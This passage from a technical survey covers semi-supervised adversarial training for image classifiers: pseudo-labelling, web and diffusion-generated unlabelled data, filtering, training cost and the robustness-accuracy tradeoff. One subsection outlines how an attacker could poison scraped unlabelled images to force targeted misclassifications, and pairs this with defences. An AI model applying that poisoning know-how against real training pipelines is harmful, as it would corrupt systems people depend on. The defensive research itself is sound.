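Image experiments show the same pattern as the theory. When Schmidt and colleagues trained on larger and larger parts of SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. To test whether the additional images need labels, Uesato and colleagues and Carmon and colleagues each trained on the same images with and without labels. The table gives robust accuracy, and its last column shows how much of the gain from labelled images remains when the labels are removed.

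| Training data | Labelled part only | Extra images without labels | Extra images with labels | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labelled and 32,000 extra | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% | 94% |
| SVHN, 1,000 labelled and 60,000 extra | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% | 91% |
| SVHN, 73,000 labelled and 531,000 extra | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% | 96% |

The first two rows come from Uesato and colleagues, who used a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on SVHN. They state that their method captures over 95% of the improvement, and in one place over 97%. The 97% figure is the ratio of the two accuracies (54.1 to 55.5), which would be high even if the unlabelled images had helped much less. The actual share of the improvement is 94% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on SVHN.

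The last row comes from Carmon and colleagues, who used a radius of 4/255. Removing 531,000 labels made the result 0.4 points worse, which is hardly more than the variation between training runs.

Clean accuracy depends much more on the labels than robust accuracy does. In ordinary training without attacks, the 73,000 labelled SVHN images gave 96.6% clean accuracy. Adding the extra images raised it to 97.1% with pseudo-labels and to 98.2% with true labels. Pseudo-labels gave less than a third of the clean accuracy gain that true labels gave, but 96% of the robust accuracy gain. We would expect this from the split of robust error into clean error and instability.

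### How few labels are enough

Carmon and colleagues varied the number of CIFAR-10 labels from 2,000 to 32,000. They added the remaining CIFAR-10 images to the unlabelled set, which already held 500,000 images from the web, so the total number of images stayed at 550,000. Fewer labels therefore affected the result mainly by making the pseudo-labels less accurate.

With 8,000 labels, robust self-training matched the best supervised model, which used all 50,000 labels and had a robust accuracy of 55.4%. The result is described as higher than 55.4% in the paper's main text, but as comparable in the appendix. With 2,000 labels, robust accuracy was about 2 points lower than the supervised model's. Certified accuracy followed the same pattern, with 8,000 labels enough to match full supervision.

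The model with 8,000 labels also had 500,000 extra images that the supervised model was not trained on, so the comparison does not show that 8,000 labels alone can replace 50,000. The experiment also depended on more than 8,000 labels, because Carmon and colleagues picked the extra images from a much larger collection using a classifier trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels. They expect that training this classifier on fewer labels would change the results little.

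The pseudo-labels came from a classifier trained only on the labelled images. Carmon and colleagues expected much better results if a semi-supervised classifier produced them, and later experiments confirmed this.

### How many unlabelled images are enough

Carmon and colleagues kept all 50,000 labels and trained on random subsets of the 500,000 unlabelled web images. Using 100,000 of these images raised robust accuracy by roughly 3.5 points, about half the gain of roughly 7 points from the full set. Each time the number of images grew by the same factor, the gain was smaller.

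They warn against extending this trend. They used the same adversarial training settings for every subset, and the model trained with 40,000 extra images did worse than the supervised model. They suspect that the settings did not suit such a small set. Larger sets may need longer training and larger networks before they help. They conclude only that the benefit probably levels off at around 500,000 images for their network and computing budget.

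Uesato and colleagues found that robust accuracy rose and then fell as they used more unlabelled images. Their combined method, UAT++, had 59.4% robust accuracy with 100,000 web images, 62.2% with 200,000 and 58.0% with 500,000. Clean accuracy also fell, from 85.9% with 200,000 images to 78.3% with 500,000. They attribute the decline to the larger number of unsuitable images in the biggest set. The network may also have been too small for that set, since with the larger training sets robust accuracy was low even on the training images, and deeper networks did better.

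This problem does not arise when the unlabelled images come from the dataset itself. When Zhang, Wu and Yang trained their method, WSCAT, with more unlabelled data from the original training sets, its combined score for clean and robust accuracy generally rose.

### Better pseudo-labels when labels are very scarce

With only a few labels per class, an ordinary classifier produces poor pseudo-labels. Uesato and colleagues still saw a benefit on CIFAR-10 when 48% of the pseudo-labels were wrong, but errors do more harm on harder datasets. *Revisiting Semi-supervised Adversarial Robustness via Noise-aware Online Robust Distillation* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2024) reports that on CIFAR-100, raising the share of wrong pseudo-labels from 30% to about 50% cut robust accuracy by around 20% and clean accuracy by around 30%.

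SNORD first trains the pseudo-labelling classifier with a semi-supervised method such as FixMatch. Two further changes reduce the effect of the remaining pseudo-label errors on the robust network.

The first is to mix the classifier's full set of probabilities, p(x), with a single class drawn at random from those probabilities:

target = λ p(x) + (1 − λ) · (the drawn class)

Suppose the classifier gives an image a 70% chance of being a cat and a 30% chance of being a dog, and λ is 0.5. In 70% of draws the drawn class is cat and the target is 85% cat. In the rest it is dog and the target is 65% dog. A wrong class can therefore be replaced in a later draw, whereas an ordinary pseudo-label stays fixed throughout training. Labelled images are treated the same way, except that the true class replaces the drawn one.

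Averaged over many draws, the target for an unlabelled image is p(x), so the average classification loss is the same as when training on p(x) directly. Any advantage of drawing a class over training on p(x) must therefore come from the variation between draws. Wu and colleagues found that drawing a class worked better than always taking the most likely one.

The other change is to keep training the pseudo-labelling classifier alongside the robust network. At each epoch, the classifier labels slightly altered copies of the images, so the targets improve and vary over time. The robust network then trains with the same kind of loss as in robust self-training.

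Wu and colleagues measured the effect of each change under AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255.

| Version | CIFAR-10, 1% of labels | CIFAR-100, 5% of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels from ordinary training | 31.7% | 14.5% |
| Pseudo-labels from semi-supervised training | 48.7% | 22.8% |
| With mixed targets | 49.1% | 23.1% |
| With continued training of the classifier | 48.3% | 23.3% |
| With both (SNORD) | 49.5% | 23.4% |

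Better pseudo-labels account for 17.0 of the 17.8 points gained on CIFAR-10 and 8.3 of the 8.9 on CIFAR-100. Most of the benefit therefore comes from generating the pseudo-labels with an existing semi-supervised method instead of an ordinary classifier, which requires no change to adversarial training.

A pre-trained model can also supply the pseudo-labels. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* reports that, with 1% or 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels, pseudo-labels from CLIP gave higher robust accuracy than those from a classifier trained for the task. CLIP learned from captioned images, so this approach needs fewer labels for the new task because it relies on text that people had already written.

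### Training without guessed labels

Another approach, online targets, uses the unlabelled images to make predictions stable without guessing the images' classes. On SVHN with 1,000 labels, Uesato and colleagues gained 16.9 points of robust accuracy this way, close to the 18.4 points from UAT++, which adds pseudo-labels. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, online targets gained only about 13 points, compared with 21.6 for UAT++.

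Adversarial pre-training uses no class predictions in its main stage. The network compares images with one another to learn features that stay stable under attack, and a short second stage then trains it to classify. ACL and its successor DynACL++ work this way. The second stage still uses pseudo-labels, but the network is already fairly stable by then.

Wu and colleagues compared DynACL++ with SNORD and with their own version of UAT++, whose pseudo-labels came from a classifier trained in the ordinary way. All three methods used a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network. The table shows their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

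| Labels | UAT++ | DynACL++ | SNORD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 (0.1%) | 11.3% | 44.3% | 47.1% |
| 90 (0.2%) | 17.9% | 44.5% | 49.7% |
| 450 (1%) | 27.2% | 47.0% | 49.5% |
| 2,250 (5%) | 42.7% | 48.0% | 49.3% |
| 4,500 (10%) | 46.1% | 48.6% | 49.1% |

With 45 labels, UAT++ is barely better than guessing, while DynACL++ is already close to its best result and SNORD does better than both. Between 90 and 4,500 labels, SNORD's robust accuracy hardly changes, but its clean accuracy rises from 76.8% to 82.7%. As on SVHN, more labels mainly improve clean accuracy.

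These counts leave out the validation data. Wu and colleagues set aside 5,000 images, a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set, for validation. If they used the labels of those images to choose settings, a practitioner with only 90 labels could not repeat the procedure. Oliver and colleagues raised the same objection to semi-supervised experiments in 2018.

Datasets with more classes need more labels. On CIFAR-100, SNORD's robust accuracy was 19.0% with 450 labels, 22.5% with 900 and 23.9% with 4,500. DynACL++ was within one percentage point of SNORD with 450 labels and with 4,500. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SNORD reached 15.3% with a tenth of the labels and 16.7% with a fifth, compared with 17.4% for TRADES trained on all the labels.

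Pre-training can add to the benefit of better pseudo-labels, but only when the pseudo-labels are already good. On CIFAR-10 with 450 labels, starting SNORD from DynACL++ weights raised robust accuracy from 49.5% to 50.4%. Doing the same on CIFAR-100 with 2,250 labels, where more than 40% of the pseudo-labels were wrong, made no useful difference.

### Adjusting the training to each image

Two other methods for scarce labels also take their pseudo-labels from a semi-supervised classifier, then change how the robust network learns from each image. *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (Ye, Kannan and Prasanna, 2024) proposes one and compares it with the other, adaptively weighted regularisation (Yang, Kong and Kim, 2023).

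Adaptively weighted regularisation multiplies the KL penalty for each image by a weight. If the pseudo-label gives all its probability to one class ŷ, the weight is

w = ½ pθ(ŷ | x) + ½ (1 − pθ(ŷ | x′))

where x′ is the attacked image. Suppose the network gives ŷ a probability of 0.9 on the clean image. If an attack lowers this to 0.3, the weight is 0.8. If the attack has no effect, it is 0.5. The method therefore concentrates on images that the network classifies as the pseudo-label says but that an attack can still change. An image whose pseudo-label the network rejects gets less weight than one it accepts when both are equally weak under attack, which limits the influence of doubtful labels.

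Margin-based interpolation adjusts the strength of the attack for each image. A full-strength attack carries some images far past the decision boundary because they start so close to it, while others barely cross. The method runs one PGD attack, then searches the straight line between the clean and attacked images. It chooses the point furthest from the clean image at which the highest class score exceeds the labelled class's score by no more than a set threshold. For an unlabelled image, it replaces the labelled class's score with an average of the class scores weighted by the pseudo-label's probabilities. Finding the point takes a few forward passes and no further attacks.

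Ye and colleagues also vary the maximum radius during training, raising it from zero to 10/255 over the first 70 epochs and then lowering it to 8/255. They apply the KL penalty to both full-strength and weakened attacks, because training on weakened attacks alone gives less protection against AutoAttack.

The following results are for CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, except that SNORD used 4,500. Robust accuracy is again measured under AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255.

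| Training method | Source of pseudo-labels | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust self-training | Ordinary training | Wide ResNet 28-10 | 73.2% | 42.9% |
| WSCAT | Mean Teacher | Wide ResNet 28-10 | 80.9% | 52.2% |
| Robust self-training | FixMatch | Wide ResNet 28-5 | 82.7% | 50.7% |
| UAT++ | FixMatch | Wide ResNet 28-5 | 84.5% | 49.3% |
| Margin-based interpolation | FixMatch | Wide ResNet 28-5 | 83.3% | 51.2% |
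| Adaptive weighting | FixMatch | Wide ResNet 28-5 | 84.2% | 51.7% |
| Interpolation and adaptive weighting | FixMatch | Wide ResNet 28-5 | 84.6% | 52.0% |
| SNORD | Semi-supervised, updated during training | ResNet-18 | 82.7% | 49.1% |

Zhang, Wu and Yang ran the first two methods, Ye and colleagues the next five, and Wu and colleagues the last. Small differences between one team's results and another's mean little, because the teams used different networks and training settings.

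Robust self-training was 7.8 points more robust with FixMatch pseudo-labels than with ordinary ones, even though the network trained with the FixMatch pseudo-labels was only half as wide. The FixMatch classifier had 95.1% clean accuracy, compared with 78.9% for the ordinary classifier. WSCAT's lead of more than 9 points over robust self-training is therefore weak evidence of how the two would compare with equally good pseudo-labels.

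Once the pseudo-labels are good, changing the loss or the attack adds at most 1.3 points on CIFAR-10. The effect can be larger but less reliable on other data. On SVHN with 1,000 labels, robust self-training had 49.1% robust accuracy. Adaptive weighting lowered this to 45.0%, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points over three runs, while combining it with interpolation gave 53.2%. On CIFAR-100 with 4,000 labels, all five methods that Ye and colleagues tested had robust accuracy between 25.1% and 26.4%.

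## Selecting unlabelled data and limiting training time

An unlabelled image helps only if it resembles the images the classifier will have to recognise, and every extra image adds training time. For the 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10, researchers took extra images from the web and had to filter them, because most web images show none of the dataset's ten classes. Later researchers used artificial images instead and looked for ways to train on fewer of them.

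### Filtering 80 million web images

The 80 Million Tiny Images dataset contains 79,302,017 colour pictures of 32 × 32 pixels. Its creators collected them by entering keywords into image search engines, and people later sorted a small part of the collection by hand to make CIFAR-10. The keywords are a poor guide to what the other pictures show, so Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier to find the ones relevant to CIFAR-10.

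1. Combine the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with a million random web images whose keywords do not appear in CIFAR-10. The web images form an eleventh class, "none of these".
2. Train a Wide ResNet 28-10 on the eleven classes. Give the loss on the eleventh class a weight of 0.1 to make up for its size, and keep the version of the network that best separates CIFAR-10 from web images. This version was right 93.8% of the time.
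3. Remove every web image within an ℓ2 distance of 2000/255, or about 7.8, of any CIFAR-10 test image.
4. Run the network on the remaining 65.8 million images. For each of the ten classes, keep the 50,000 images that it most confidently assigns to that class.

Step 3 prevents the network from training on near-copies of the test images, which would inflate its test accuracy. Uesato and colleagues at first removed only exact copies, and their robust accuracies were roughly 0.5 to 2 points higher than after they also removed near-copies. That gap is at least as large as many of the differences between methods.

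Carmon and colleagues chose a generous distance threshold of 7.8, which allows a typical difference of 36 in each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255. This step removed 13.5 million images, 17% of the collection. Most of them were probably plain, low-contrast pictures rather than copies, but the loss hardly mattered because so many images remained.

The final selection still contains mistakes. Many of the images selected as frogs or deer show neither animal, but Carmon and colleagues estimate that 90 to 95% of the images overall are relevant. They chose not to refine the filter, partly because anyone using the method on another task would also have imperfect data.

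### Why one selection helped and another did harm

Uesato and colleagues first filtered the same collection by keyword, keeping about 2 million images whose keyword named a CIFAR-10 class or a type of it, such as a breed of dog. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier then estimated the probability that each image belonged to the class matching its keyword. They dropped images with a probability below 0.5 and kept the top 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 per class.

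Adding 500,000 images improved results for Carmon and colleagues but worsened them for Uesato and colleagues. The table shows Uesato and colleagues' results under MultiTargeted, a strong attack that tries to make the network assign each image to each wrong class in turn. All four networks have the same depth.

| Web images added to CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (TRADES) | 84.92% | 52.58% |
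| 100,000 | 86.04% | 52.64% |
| 200,000 | 85.85% | 53.35% |
| 500,000 | 78.34% | 48.99% |

Uesato and colleagues attribute the drop to irrelevant images, which is plausible given how they selected the data. Their keywords matched about a million pictures of dogs but only some 50,000 of deer or frogs. To get 50,000 images for a rare class, they had to accept almost anything that passed the filter and repeat some images. Their classifier also had no "none of these" class, so it could reject a picture only when its confidence was low.

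Uesato and colleagues built their larger sets by going further down the ranking, so size and quality changed together. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that a larger set of the same quality would be harmful. Carmon and colleagues used random subsets, which kept quality constant, and accuracy generally rose with size. Neither group trained on the other's selection, so their results don't separate the effect of the images from that of the loss and the network.

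In a smaller experiment with 4,000 labels, Uesato and colleagues replaced the 32,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images with filtered web images and changed nothing else. Robust accuracy fell from 54.1% to 48.6%, but about three-quarters of the gain over supervised training remained.

In 2020 the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew the dataset because it contained offensive pictures and used derogatory terms as categories. They asked researchers to stop using it, so anyone who wants to build a new selection needs another source. Carmon and colleagues had already released their selection separately, and it remains in use. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, a 2026 conference paper by Somrita Ghosh, Yuelin Xu and Xiao Zhang, uses the same 500,000 images for training.

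### How much irrelevant data training can tolerate

Carmon and colleagues measured the effect of irrelevant images by mixing their selected images with random ones from the full collection, few of which show a CIFAR-10 class. They kept the total at 500,000 images and trained a smaller network on each mixture, once with attacks and once with random noise.

Adversarial training and stability training both still improved robustness noticeably when only half the unlabelled images were relevant. When 80% were relevant, the results were close to those for the unmixed selection. With no relevant images, the unlabelled data barely helped adversarial training but did not harm it. With stability training, accuracy fell below that of supervised training when 20% or fewer of the images were relevant. Carmon and colleagues do not explain the difference.

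In the two-Gaussian model, we can calculate how much irrelevant data costs. Suppose a share α of the unlabelled samples is relevant and the rest are pure noise, centred on zero instead of on a class centre. Self-training then gives

θ = αγμ + average of ỹᵢzᵢ

Irrelevant samples add nothing to the signal μ, so if a share α of the samples are relevant, the signal is multiplied by α. Averaging ñ samples still divides the noise by √ñ, whether or not they are relevant. Restoring the original signal-to-noise ratio therefore takes 1/α² times as many samples in total. A share α of these are relevant, so 1/α times as many relevant samples are needed.

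The earlier example needed 2.59 million unlabelled samples when all of them were relevant. The requirement rises to 4.05 million at 80% relevance and 10.4 million at 50%. Carmon and colleagues proved that, apart from a constant factor, self-training cannot avoid this increase. Removing the irrelevant half of the 10.4 million samples would leave 5.2 million, twice as many as needed, so filtering is worthwhile even when unlabelled data are plentiful.

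The model is also roughly consistent with the image experiments, where going from the unmixed selection to 80% relevance made little difference. In the model, however, the irrelevant samples have nothing in common with either class, while on real images the type of irrelevant data matters a great deal.

### Contamination by similar and dissimilar images

Two papers from 2026 examine this in ordinary semi-supervised training. Both measure only clean accuracy, so they are indirect evidence about robustness.

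Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *C-Score*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with 40 labels and 50,000 relevant unlabelled images, then added as many as 50,000 images from other datasets. The table shows clean accuracy, averaged over five runs, for two methods that use pseudo-labels.

| Images making up half the unlabelled set | FixMatch | FlexMatch |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 71.3% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.5% | 64.3% |
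| STL-10 | 63.4% | 68.4% |
| SVHN | 70.5% | 69.4% |
| MNIST | 67.8% | 70.5% |
| Random noise | 69.0% | 71.0% |

The photographs of objects in CIFAR-100 and STL-10 lowered accuracy the most. Digits and random noise had less effect on FixMatch but still lowered FlexMatch's accuracy by 8 to 10 points. Standard deviations were about 2 to 6 points, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

The confidence tests in both methods did not prevent the losses. CIFAR-100 images passed FixMatch's test only about 2% as often as CIFAR-10 images, yet accuracy fell by 9 points.

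The experiments also measured how unevenly the network distributed its predictions among the ten classes, using the KL divergence between its average prediction and an even split. When SVHN images of house numbers made up half the unlabelled set, this measure rose from 0.14 to 0.55 under FixMatch, although accuracy fell by less than a point. The paper treats the rise as damage that clean accuracy does not show, but the average includes the SVHN images. If the network put most of them into one or two classes, the measure would rise even if its predictions for CIFAR-10 images were as good as before.

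The other paper, *USE*, describes a filter to apply before training. Chen and colleagues first train a classifier on the labelled images and compute the entropy of its prediction for each unlabelled one. With 100 classes, entropy runs from zero to log 100, or about 4.6. If the images were spread evenly over this range, every interval of length 1 would contain about 22% of them. The cutoff is the lowest entropy at which the actual density drops to this level. The filter discards every image above the cutoff, where relevant images are rare.

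Filtering takes about 5% more time and requires no knowledge of which images are irrelevant. On CIFAR-100 with 200 labels, Chen and colleagues averaged clean accuracy over six levels of contamination, from 0% to 80%. With Tiny ImageNet as the contaminant, the filter raised VAT's average from 61.8% to 71.5% and FixMatch's by 1.3 points. With SVHN as the contaminant, FixMatch's average fell by about a point. The filter is therefore most useful for methods like VAT that have no confidence test.

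### Deliberately poisoned images

Anyone who collects pictures from the web risks including some that an attacker has planted. The attacker cannot label these pictures, but can choose ones that the training method will label as the attacker wants.

One attack exploits the assumption that nearby inputs share a class. To make a classifier mistake a particular picture of a ship for a cat, an attacker takes a picture of a cat that is likely to be in the labelled set and uploads a series of blends that gradually turn it into the ship. Each blend is close to the next, so training for stable predictions can spread the label "cat" along the series to the ship.

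This approach does not work against robust self-training if the pseudo-labels come from a classifier that never trained on the unlabelled images. But that classifier is ordinary, so it is vulnerable to adversarial examples. An attacker could alter pictures of ships until a similar classifier labelled them as cats, then upload them. The pseudo-labels would probably be "cat" too, and adversarial training would make the final network learn to predict "cat" everywhere within ε of each planted picture.

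In experiments by Uesato and colleagues, robust training tolerated many wrong pseudo-labels, but nobody had chosen those errors to change the prediction for a particular picture. An attacker who targets a few pictures can succeed without visibly changing average accuracy. Confidence filters offer little protection, since the attacker can choose pictures the classifier is confident about.

The most direct remedy is to use sources that outsiders cannot add pictures to, and to record where each picture came from. Removing near-duplicates within the unlabelled set can break up a series of blends. Developers can also pseudo-label the pictures with several classifiers of different designs and leave out any pictures on which the classifiers disagree. Limiting the weight of unlabelled data reduces the influence of any planted picture. An attacker who knows about these measures can try to get round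 them, so people also need to check the data in applications where a single targeted error would be serious.

### Replacing web images with generated ones

From 2021, researchers increasingly used generative models to produce the extra images. The usual choice is a diffusion model, a network trained to predict the Gaussian noise that has been added in varying amounts to real images. To produce a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. An ordinary classifier then pseudo-labels the generated images, and robust training proceeds as it does with web images.

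A diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set needs no outside images, which an attacker could poison. It also cannot copy the test images, because it was not trained on them. The images it generates usually resemble CIFAR-10, so a relevance filter is less necessary, although some may be distorted or hard to classify.

Ghosh and colleagues report that Gowal and colleagues reached about 65% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 in 2021, using 100 million generated images. In 2023, Wang and colleagues showed that better diffusion models raise robust accuracy further. Generated images are now standard for training the most robust models, and the best semi-supervised method on RobustBench uses a few hundred million.

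Ghosh and colleagues compared generated and web images on a smaller scale. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 58.4% with a million generated images and 58.6% with the 500,000 web images, but clean accuracy was lower with the generated images (85.7% against 89.7%). On SVHN, a million generated images gave almost the same robust accuracy as the dataset's own 531,000 extra photographs (75.2% against 75.3%).

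These images help even though the diffusion model has learned only from pictures that the classifier already has. This is likely because the smoothness penalty works better when applied at many different points, and a generated image provides a new point even if it contains no new information about what a cat looks like. This would also explain why generated images raised robust accuracy by 9 points but clean accuracy by less than 1.

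The drawback of generating images is the time it takes. The diffusion model that Ghosh and colleagues used made 71 images per second on an A100 graphics processor. At this rate, generating a million images takes 3.9 hours and 100 million takes 16 days, not counting the time to train on them.

### The cost of one update

The time per update depends mainly on how many times the images go through the network. A forward pass computes predictions, and a backward pass computes gradients. The table gives the number of each for a batch in which every image has a label or pseudo-label, assuming the program computes the clean prediction once and reuses it.

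| Training method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 |
| Stability training | 2 | 2 |
| VAT with K power iterations | K + 2 | K + 2 |
| VAT with K = 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Adversarial dropout | 3 | 2 full and 1 partial |
| Adversarial training, ten-step PGD | 11 | 11 |
| TRADES, ten-step PGD | 12 | 12 |

VAT uses one forward pass for the clean prediction, a forward and a backward pass for each power iteration, and another forward pass for the perturbed prediction. The classification loss and the smoothness penalty then each need a backward pass. TRADES has the same structure, with ten attack steps in place of the power iterations. In adversarial dropout, the partial pass scores the units. An image with no label or pseudo-label needs one fewer backward pass if the clean prediction is frozen.

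Backward passes that search for a perturbation are faster than those that update the weights, because they need the gradient only for the input. The table therefore somewhat overstates the relative training time of methods with many attack steps.

In the training times that Carmon and colleagues reported, noise-based self-training completed 5.6 times as many updates per processor-hour as the attack-based version, close to the factor of 6 predicted from the counts in the table. They stopped the attack-based training at 39,000 updates because it required so much computation, and expected longer training to help, though probably not dramatically.

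### Training on fewer images

Ghosh and colleagues note that faster forms of adversarial training lose some robustness. Their approach keeps each update the same but uses fewer images, so that training can finish in fewer updates. They assume that images near the decision boundary are the most useful for training a robust network, because a small perturbation can change their predicted class.

Attacking every unlabelled image to see how easily its prediction changes would take too long. Ghosh and colleagues instead use distances between the images' features in the last layer before the output.

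1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, which takes about 55 minutes for CIFAR-10, and use it to pseudo-label the unlabelled ones.
2. Record the classifier's features for each unlabelled image.
3. Group the features with k-means clustering, which finds k centres and assigns each image to the nearest.
4. For each image, subtract the distance to the nearest centre from the distance to the second nearest.
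5. Select the images with the smallest differences, then add others at random from the rest.
6. Train the robust network on the labelled and selected images.

An image that is 5.0 from its nearest cluster centre and 5.2 from the next lies almost midway between the two clusters, because the distances differ by only 0.2. An image at distances of 2.0 and 7.0, a difference of 5.0, is clearly inside one cluster. The first image would be a much better candidate for selection.

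When Ghosh and colleagues selected 200,000 of a million generated CIFAR-10 images, the best mixture had 40% near the decision boundary and 60% chosen at random. The random images keep the network from fitting only the region around the boundary.

Ghosh and colleagues select images on which a classifier is uncertain, while Chen and colleagues filter out the most uncertain ones, because the two methods start from different data. Ghosh and colleagues chose from images that were already mostly relevant, where an uncertain prediction usually means a hard example. In an unfiltered collection, it often means that the image belongs to none of the classes. Anyone using both methods should therefore filter for relevance first.

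The following results are for CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack. Training times are for one A100 processor and exclude image generation.

| Extra images used | Robust accuracy, web | Hours, web | Robust accuracy, generated | Hours, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 10.7 | 49.2% | 10.7 |
| 20%, chosen at random | 54.2% | 14.3 | 54.2% | 14.3 |
| 20%, chosen by clustering | 57.8% | 14.8 | 57.2% | 15.3 |
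| All, stopped early | 57.6% | about 14.3 | 55.9% | about 14.3 |
| All, trained fully | 58.6% | 28.5 | 58.4% | 57.1 |

Training on a fifth of the images, selected by clustering, kept robust accuracy within 0.8 points of training on the full web set and within 1.2 points of training on the full generated set. It cut training time by about half with web images and by almost three-quarters with generated ones. On SVHN, training on a tenth of the extra photographs gave 75.2% robust accuracy, compared with 75.3% for all of them, and took 3.9 hours instead of 8.4.

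Most of this saving comes from stopping sooner. An epoch in these experiments is 50,000 images, whatever the size of the dataset. Training ran for 100 epochs on the selected images, compared with 200 on the full web set and 400 on the full generated set. When Ghosh and colleagues stopped training on all the web images after 100 epochs, robust accuracy was only 0.2 points lower than with the selected images. Someone who already has the web images can therefore save almost as much time by stopping early, without clustering. For generated images, the advantage of selection is larger, at 1.3 points.

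Early stopping worked only with a suitable learning rate schedule. The figures in the table come from a schedule that cuts the learning rate sharply at epochs 75 and 90. With a schedule that lowers the rate smoothly, robust accuracy on the full web set was 50.4% at epoch 100, probably because the learning rate was still too high.

Ghosh and colleagues also tried the method on detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using 852 labelled images and 5,910 unlabelled images from another collection. Robust accuracy was 53% with a random tenth of the unlabelled images, 56% with a tenth chosen by clustering and 58% with all of them. These differences mean little, because 3 points correspond to five of the roughly 170 test images and a classifier that always gave the same answer would score about 50%.

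Another drawback of selecting from generated images is that all of them must be generated first. Ghosh and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the diffusion model to produce images near the boundary directly. They added a penalty on the difference between an image's distances to the two nearest centres, which they computed from the labelled images. About 10 to 20 epochs were enough, and much longer training made the images worse and less varied.

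With this model they generated only 200,000 images and reached 57.4% robust accuracy, about the same as when they selected 200,000 from a million. The whole process, including generation, took 15.7 hours, compared with 19.1 hours for selection and 61.0 hours for training fully on the million images.

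## Measuring robust accuracy and clean accuracy together

Robust training often lowers clean accuracy, so a method should be judged on both robust and clean accuracy. Unlabelled data can raise both, but showing this requires strong attacks and a well-trained supervised baseline. Two leading robust accuracy results from 2019 fell by 3 and 8 points under stronger attacks.

### Why robust training can lower clean accuracy

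The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues classified its CIFAR-10 training images correctly with and without an attack, so it was flexible enough to fit both aims on those images. It lost accuracy only on new images, where its clean test accuracy was 8 points below that of an ordinarily trained network.

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) reproduced this in a small regression problem where a single predictor can be accurate on both clean and perturbed inputs. Almost all inputs are whole numbers, and a few lie slightly to either side, such as 2.8 and 3.2. The correct output is the input rounded to the nearest whole number, plus some noise, so the ideal predictor is a staircase function and a small perturbation of the input never changes the correct output.

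With 40 samples, ordinary training fits a straight line that is correct at every whole number, including those missing from the sample, and slightly wrong at the rare points in between. Robust training has to give 2.8, 3 and 3.2 the same output, so it fits a curve with a flat step at each sampled number. This more complicated curve does badly where samples are missing. For example, a smooth curve that has just flattened at the last sampled number tends to stay flat beyond it, when it should keep rising.

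With 25,000 samples, the training set includes every whole number, and robust training gives a lower clean error than ordinary training. Raghunathan and colleagues saw part of this pattern on CIFAR-10, where the gap in clean error between robust and ordinary training shrank as they used more labelled images.

Robust training does not always lower clean accuracy. In a modified problem where the correct output was the same everywhere, the robust predictor was also the simple one, and robust training had lower clean error than standard training at every sample size. It also lowered clean error on MNIST, most of all with few samples.

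### How an ordinary model's predictions repair the loss

In the staircase problem, the straight line gives correct outputs at whole numbers with no labelled sample. Robust self-training uses the line to label new inputs, then builds the steps at those heights. With 1,000 unlabelled inputs, its clean error was about the same as ordinary training's.

The same group proved a more general result a year later in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. The paper's three-dimensional example, with numbers added here, shows the mechanism. The true output is y = x₁ + x₃, so the correct coefficients are (1, 0, 1). The only labelled sample is (0, 0, 1), with output 1. A perturbation adds (1, 1, −1) to an input, which leaves the true output unchanged. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent, with mean zero and variances 1 and 9.

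Many sets of coefficients fit one sample, and training picks the smallest. In robust training, the coefficients must also give the perturbed sample, (1, 1, 0), an output of 1.

| Training | Coefficients | Mean squared error on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, 0, 1) | 1.0 |
| Robust | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 2.5 |
| Robust self-training | (0.9, 0.1, 1) | 0.1 |

The extra training point is correct, yet it raises the error from 1.0 to 2.5. Robust training splits the missing coefficient evenly between x₁ and x₂, although a mistake on x₂ adds nine times as much error as the same mistake on x₁. If both variances were 1, robust training would have lowered the error to 0.5.

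The variances can be estimated from unlabelled inputs. Among the stable predictors that fit the labelled sample, robust self-training selects the one whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary model's. Changing the second coefficient would shift those predictions a lot, so robust self-training mostly adjusts the first.

The theorem states that robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the ordinary model that supplied the pseudo-labels, and that its robust error equals its clean error. It has strict conditions:

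- The true function is linear and the labels have no noise.
- No allowed perturbation changes the true output.
- The model fits every labelled sample exactly and is perfectly stable on all inputs.
- The covariance of the inputs is known exactly, as it would be with unlimited unlabelled data.

A neural network trained on photographs meets none of these conditions exactly, so the theorem explains a mechanism but doesn't guarantee the result for such a network. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, adding self-training to the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and robust accuracy under a 20-step attack from 45.8% to 58.5%. Ordinary training reached 95.2% clean accuracy, so self-training recovered a little over half of the clean accuracy lost to PGD training. At small perturbation radii, self-training gave higher clean accuracy than ordinary training,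 whatever the number of labels.

Self-training also helped where supervised robust training had not reduced clean accuracy. Supervised robust training against rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts already gave slightly higher clean accuracy than ordinary training. Adding the 500,000 web images raised clean accuracy from 95.0% to 95.8% and robust accuracy from 73.9% to 75.1%.

### When the two aims truly conflict

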